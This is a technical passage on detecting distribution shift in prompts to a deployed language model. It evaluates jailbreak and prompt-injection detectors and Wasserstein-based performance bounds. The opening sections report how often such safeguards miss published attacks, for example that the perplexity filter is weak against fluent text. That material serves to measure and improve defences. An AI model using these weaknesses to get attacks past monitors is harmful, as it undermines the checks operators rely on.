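Tehabsim and colleagues also measured how often detectors flag harmless prompts from a different dataset. They tested MTK, three other detectors that use a model's internal states or gradients, and a perplexity filter on four chat models and twelve families of attacks. They set each threshold to flag 5% of Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, MTK then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of prompts.

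Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought MTK's false positive rate back to between 3% and 5%, but MTK then caught only 55% to 74% of attacks on average. At a target false positive rate of 1%, no detector based on the model's internals caught more than 42%. The best was a simple classifier on Llama 3's hidden states, which flagged 2 of 500 harmless prompts. With one attack per 1,000 prompts, roughly 9% of its alarms would be correct, and it would miss more than half of the attacks.

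Much of this does not show up in AUROC. For one family of attacks on Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.94, yet it caught only 11% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The perplexity filter was the most uneven across attack families. At the 1% target, it caught every attack in that family on three of the four models, but its average over all twelve families was only 9% to 17%, because it is weak against fluent text. These were published attacks that were not designed to evade the detectors.

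Trained classifiers also wrongly flag harmless prompts that differ from their training data. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a prompt-injection classifier flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related topics from outside sources, even though its F1 score (which combines precision and the share of attacks caught) was above 0.98 on familiar data. They tried every threshold on three classifiers they had trained, and none combined an F1 of at least 0.95 with a false positive rate of at most 10% on the outside prompts. Training on more harmless prompts that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts, but most false alarms on the outside prompts remained.

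These rates come from deliberately difficult prompts and would be lower in ordinary traffic. But a simple word-based classifier also flagged 25% of harmless legal prompts, while catching attacks as well as before. At that rate, if 120 of every 1,000 prompts to the shop after the recall were legal questions, the filter would block about 30 of them.

An operator can check for this problem before deployment. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests malicious-prompt classifiers by holding out each of 18 datasets in turn as the test set. The shop could do the same with kinds of harmless prompt, for example by removing all legal questions from the reference and calibration data and counting how many the detector then flags. Repeating this for gift messages, other languages and pasted order histories would give a range of false positive rates for kinds of harmless prompt missing from the detector's data.

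## Whether a larger distance means worse performance

A distance alarm shows that the prompts have changed, but the operator mainly wants to know whether the model's answers have become worse. A theorem in optimal transport connects the two. Suppose a loss gives each answer a number that is higher for worse answers, and the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two embeddings. Then a shift from the reference distribution $P$ to the current distribution $Q$ changes the average loss $\ell$ by at most

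$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\big|\le L\,W_1(P,Q)$$

The optimal transport plan pairs reference prompts with current ones so that the average distance between paired prompts is as small as possible. That average is $W_1$. If the two prompts in a pair are a distance $d$ apart, their losses differ by at most $Ld$, so the average loss changes by at most $L\,W_1$. With $L=2$ and $W_1=0.05$, this limit is 0.1. If the loss is the probability of a wrong answer, an error rate of 8% could rise to at most 18%.

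*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) derives this kind of bound from the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem. According to the theorem, $W_1$ equals the largest difference between the two distributions' averages of any function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The bound is therefore as tight as possible without more information about the loss.

$W_2$ is never smaller than $W_1$, so it also gives a valid bound, though a looser one. The sliced distance is never larger than $W_1$, so it does not give a valid bound. In the online shop's recall, where legal questions are 0.98 from ordinary ones, $W_1$ is about 0.10 and the sliced distance is about 0.003. With $L=2$, $W_1$ gives a bound of 0.2, while the sliced distance gives 0.006, which the real change could easily exceed.

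### The unknown constant

Nobody knows $L$ for a deployed language model, and it may be very large. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If two prompts are 0.01 apart and the model gets only one of them right, $L$ is at least 100. The limit for the recall is then at least 10, although an error rate cannot change by more than 1. Grading more answers can't establish a safe value for $L$, because $L$ is the largest ratio over all possible pairs of prompts, and an ungraded pair may have a larger ratio than any graded so far.

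Chen and Xia (2026) acknowledge in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that this constant is hard to analyze for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They suggest measuring the shift in a model's internal representations, because the step from there to the output is often a simple classifier whose constant is easy to find. This works less well for a model that generates long answers, since every new token goes through the whole network again.

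Sampling error adds to the problem. In the earlier example, two samples of 1,000 prompts were 0.70 apart without any shift. With $L=2$, that distance would allow a change of 1.4. Chen and Xia reduce this bias by splitting each sample in half. They average the squared distances between the two samples, subtract the average squared distance between halves of the same sample, and take the square root. The result was accurate in their simulations, where every point moved by the same amount. For the recall, with distances of 0.73 between samples and 0.70 within them, the method gives about 0.2, twice the true distance.

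In the recall example, only a tenth of the prompts have changed from ordinary questions to legal ones, so the error rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points, whatever the value of $L$. This simpler argument works better here than the transport bound, which is more useful when nearly every prompt changes slightly, for example because customers start writing a little more formally.

### Large distances without harm

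The bound limits how much a shift can hurt performance, but performance can also stay the same or improve. Suppose the shop's model gets 10% of ordinary questions wrong. If it gets 40% of legal questions wrong, the recall raises its overall error rate from 10.6% to 13.6%. If it gets 10% of legal questions wrong, the overall rate stays the same, and if it gets 5% wrong, the rate falls from 9.9% to 9.4%. The Wasserstein distance is the same in all three cases. *Rainproof* reports a real example in which its filter discarded most of the medical texts even though the model translated them well.

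The theorem therefore shows that the average loss changes little when the distance is small, but it doesn't show that performance gets worse when the distance is large. If $L$ really is 2 and the true distance is 0.01, the average loss can't have changed by more than 0.02.

### Correct answers that change

Even a distance of zero is no reassurance if the correct answers have changed, as when the shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14. Chen and Xia add a separate term for such changes:

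$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + L_h L'_\ell\,S_{\text{cov}} + L_\ell\,S_{\text{cpt}}$$

Here $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the average losses before and after the shift, and $S_{\text{cov}}$ is an entropy-regularized transport distance between the inputs. The constant $L_h$ bounds how fast the model's output changes with its input. $L'_\ell$ and $L_\ell$ bound how fast the loss changes with the output and with the correct answer, respectively. $S_{\text{cpt}}$ is the average distance between the correct answers for the inputs paired by the transport plan.

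Suppose 5% of customers ask about returns between 14 and 30 days after purchase, and a change from yes to no counts as a distance of 1. Then $S_{\text{cpt}}$ is 0.05 even though the prompts are identical. Estimating $S_{\text{cpt}}$ requires correct answers for both samples.

The extra term can be the larger one. Chen and Xia trained a model to predict the stability of enzymes from 60 families and tested it on 120 other families. Changes in the relation between inputs and answers caused most of the model's failures. On two image collections, their estimated bound rose and fell with the test error, but it was loose on the harder collection, and they ran no tests on text.

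The correct answer can also depend on something missing from the embedding. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes facts that are absent from the text, such as who wrote it, from information that the text contains but its representation loses. For example, online and in-store customers might both type "Can I return this?" although different rules apply to them. If a larger share of these questions comes from in-store customers, the error rate may rise while the distance stays at zero. Lin and colleagues show that performance estimates can be too optimistic when they adjust only for visible changes.

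### An error bound for a text detector

A right-or-wrong loss jumps from 0 to 1, which is why $L$ can be so large. Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, avoid this difficulty by bounding how fast a score changes and then counting the cases near the threshold. Their detector judges whether a person or a language model wrote a text. It adds a learned vector to the hidden states of a fixed model, averages some of the resulting states, and scales the average to length 1. If $f(x)$ is the result for text $x$, the score is

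$$S(x)=\kappa\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)\cdot f(x)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the typical directions for machine and human text, and $\kappa$ describes how tightly each group clusters. Both directions have length 1, so their difference has length 2 at most, and the score changes by at most $2\kappa$ per unit of distance.

Liang and Li set the threshold $\tau$ on $n$ human texts so that the detector flags a share $\alpha$ of them. Suppose that later human texts lie within a Wasserstein-1 distance $E$ of the old ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new false positive rate is at most

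$$\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}+\frac1n+P_0(\tau-\varepsilon\le S\le\tau)+\frac{2\kappa E}{\varepsilon}$$

for any positive $\varepsilon$, where $P_0$ is the old distribution of human text. The second and third terms allow for setting the threshold on a finite sample. The other two come from the shift. A text that moves less than $\varepsilon/2\kappa$ can cross the threshold only if its score was already within $\varepsilon$ of it, and the fourth term counts those texts. The last term limits the share that moves further, because an average movement of $E$ leaves room for only so many long moves. The bound on missed machine texts has the same structure.

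With $\kappa=1$, $E=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the last term is 0.2. Even if no human text scored between the threshold and 0.5 below it, a detector set to a false positive rate of 1% on 1,000 texts could have a rate as high as about 25% after the shift, at 95% confidence. Liang and Li conclude that performance degrades gracefully under shift, but this limit is too loose to predict much about real performance. When a language model polished the machine-written texts in one of their experiments, the share that the detector caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97% to 24%.

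The bounds also treat human and machine text separately, so an operator could not measure $E$ from the unlabeled stream without first knowing which recent texts belong to each group.

### Performance on shifted prompts

The largest direct evidence on prompts comes from LENS, the framework that Seegmiller and Preum used to measure shifts in WildChat. They also tested whether models trained on one set of prompts do worse on another. They built 192 pairs of training and test sets:

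- 64 pairs over time, from 12 equal-sized periods that they call months.
- 56 pairs between user groups, which they defined by when people began using the service and how many prompts they sent per day.
- 72 pairs between nine regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

They fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models. For every pair, they also trained a comparison model on prompts from the same source as the test set. GPT-4o then judged which model gave better answers to 100 test prompts.

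They measured the shift in three ways besides MAUVE. The first is the Δ-score, the probability that a new prompt is more typical of the old prompts than another old prompt is, so 0.5 means no shift. The second is the fine-tuned model's perplexity on the new prompts, and the third is BLEU, which compares the wording of old and new prompts. Lower values mean more shift for every measure except perplexity. The win, loss and tie rates below do not quite add up to 100%.

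| Shift | MAUVE | Δ-score | Perplexity | BLEU | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.0086 | 0.57 | – | – | – |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.0075 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.0100 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Region | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.0186 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The shift between user groups is the smallest of the three by all four measures, yet models lost performance almost as often between user groups as between regions, and twice as often as over time. An operator relying on any of these measures would have wrongly expected the smallest loss between user groups.

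Part of the contrast comes from the comparison models' training data. For user groups and regions, the comparison model trained only on prompts from the group or region under test. For time, it trained on all months up to the test month, so its data overlapped with the other model's. For example, when one model trained on months 0 to 3 and the comparison model on months 0 to 7, half of the comparison model's data came from months 0 to 3. This overlap reduced the comparison model's advantage, which would lower the loss rate across months.

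The loss rates also don't show how far quality fell, because a model could lose 73% of comparisons, the average here, by small margins. A loss rate for random splits would show how much of the result comes from the experimental setup, but Seegmiller and Preum don't report one. Leaving out ties, two equally good models should each win about half the comparisons, and the result over time was not far from that, with the older models losing 54%.

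Within one kind of shift, the measures were more informative. Over time, both the shift measured by MAUVE and the loss rate tended to grow with the gap between training and test months. Among regions, a model trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of comparisons on prompts from California, below the regional average of 88%. That pair also had an unusually high MAUVE of 0.54. But MAUVE also averaged 0.54 for shifts over time, where models lost only 44% of comparisons, so the same score can accompany very different loss rates. The average MAUVE across regions may also be close to the measure's minimum.

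None of the four measures is a Wasserstein or Fisher-Rao distance. Seegmiller and Preum mention a transport measure, word mover score, as another option for LENS but do not use it. Their results do not show whether a transport distance would have tracked the losses better.

### A negative correlation with Wasserstein distance

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, compared a Wasserstein distance with a loss of performance, though for detectors of AI-written text rather than models answering prompts. They trained five detectors to distinguish ChatGPT's answers from human ones, then tested them on answers from five other language models. They reduced DeBERTa embeddings of the answers to 64 dimensions, fitted a normal distribution to each model's embeddings, and measured the Wasserstein distance between that distribution and ChatGPT's.

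Detectors tended to lose less AUROC on models further from ChatGPT. The rank correlations between distance and AUROC loss were negative on both HC3, a set of questions from several fields, and ELI5, a set of Reddit questions.

| Distance | HC3: correlation | HC3: p-value | ELI5: correlation | ELI5: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-2 | −0.369 | 0.070 | −0.322 | 0.117 |
| KL divergence | −0.298 | 0.148 | −0.443 | 0.027 |

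Neither Wasserstein correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the KL divergence correlation on ELI5 is, and it would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four tests. The study's Fréchet distance is the square of the Wasserstein-2 distance, so its correlations are identical to the Wasserstein ones and add no evidence.

Even these p-values are too low. They are based on 25 data points, one for each combination of detector and language model, but a model's distance from ChatGPT is the same for all five detectors, so each dataset has only five different distances. With five independent points, a rank correlation would have to be exactly 1 or −1 to be significant at the 5% level.

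Baidya and colleagues interpret the pattern as "proximity-confusion", in which models that write more like ChatGPT confuse the detectors more. The two Qwen models were closest to ChatGPT and caused the largest drops in detector performance. For example, one detector's AUROC on HC3 fell by 0.085 on the smaller Qwen model, at a distance of 0.68 from ChatGPT, but by only 0.009 on Llama 2, at a distance of 0.82.

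The direction of the shift may explain better than its size why a detector trained on ChatGPT's answers performs worst on similar ones. Suppose human text lies at 0 on a line, ChatGPT's text at 1, and the detector's threshold at 0.5. Text at 2 is a distance of 1 from ChatGPT's text but is even easier to detect, while text at 0.4 is only 0.6 away and the detector misses it. The distance from ChatGPT's text does not show whether the new text has moved towards human writing or away from it.

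The study is too small to establish that larger distances go with smaller losses. But it also doesn't support the opposite assumption, which operators make when they treat a larger distance as a more serious alarm.

### Checking the distance against graded answers

Some methods estimate performance without grading any new answers. The most common, importance weighting, gives more weight to graded reference prompts that resemble current traffic. After the recall, each legal question in the reference sample would count six times as much as before. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods usually assume the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed. Other methods use the model's own outputs, such as its confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that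 a shift amplifies the model's biases, which makes these estimates track its real performance less closely.

It is safer to grade some current answers, and the transport plan's ranking of prompts can help the team choose which ones. Suppose that after the recall the team grades 100 legal and 100 ordinary answers and finds error rates of 40% and 10%. Since the share of legal questions rose by 10 points, the change in mix added about 0.10 × (0.40 − 0.10), or 3 percentage points, to the overall error rate, with a margin of error of about 1 point. Comparing random samples of 200 answers from before and after the recall would give a margin of about 6 points, too wide to detect a 3-point change.

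That calculation assumes the error rate within each group has stayed the same. It would miss the effect of the new return period, so the team also needs to grade a random sample of recent answers against the current rules.

To learn whether the distance predicts errors in general, the team can grade random samples from many past batches and compute the rank correlation between distance and error rate. With 30 independent batches, the correlation must be at least about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level. Each batch also needs enough graded answers. At an error rate of 10%, grading 200 answers gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so differences of 2 or 3 points between batches would mostly be noise. Batches from consecutive weeks are not independent, because distance and errors can both drift upward for unrelated reasons.

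The LENS results suggest doing this separately for each kind of shift, such as new topics, new customer groups and changes over time. If errors rise with distance for new topics, the team can set the alarm for new topics at the distance where the error rate has usually become unacceptable. If they don't, the team can still use the distance to decide when to grade more answers, but not to judge how serious the shift is.
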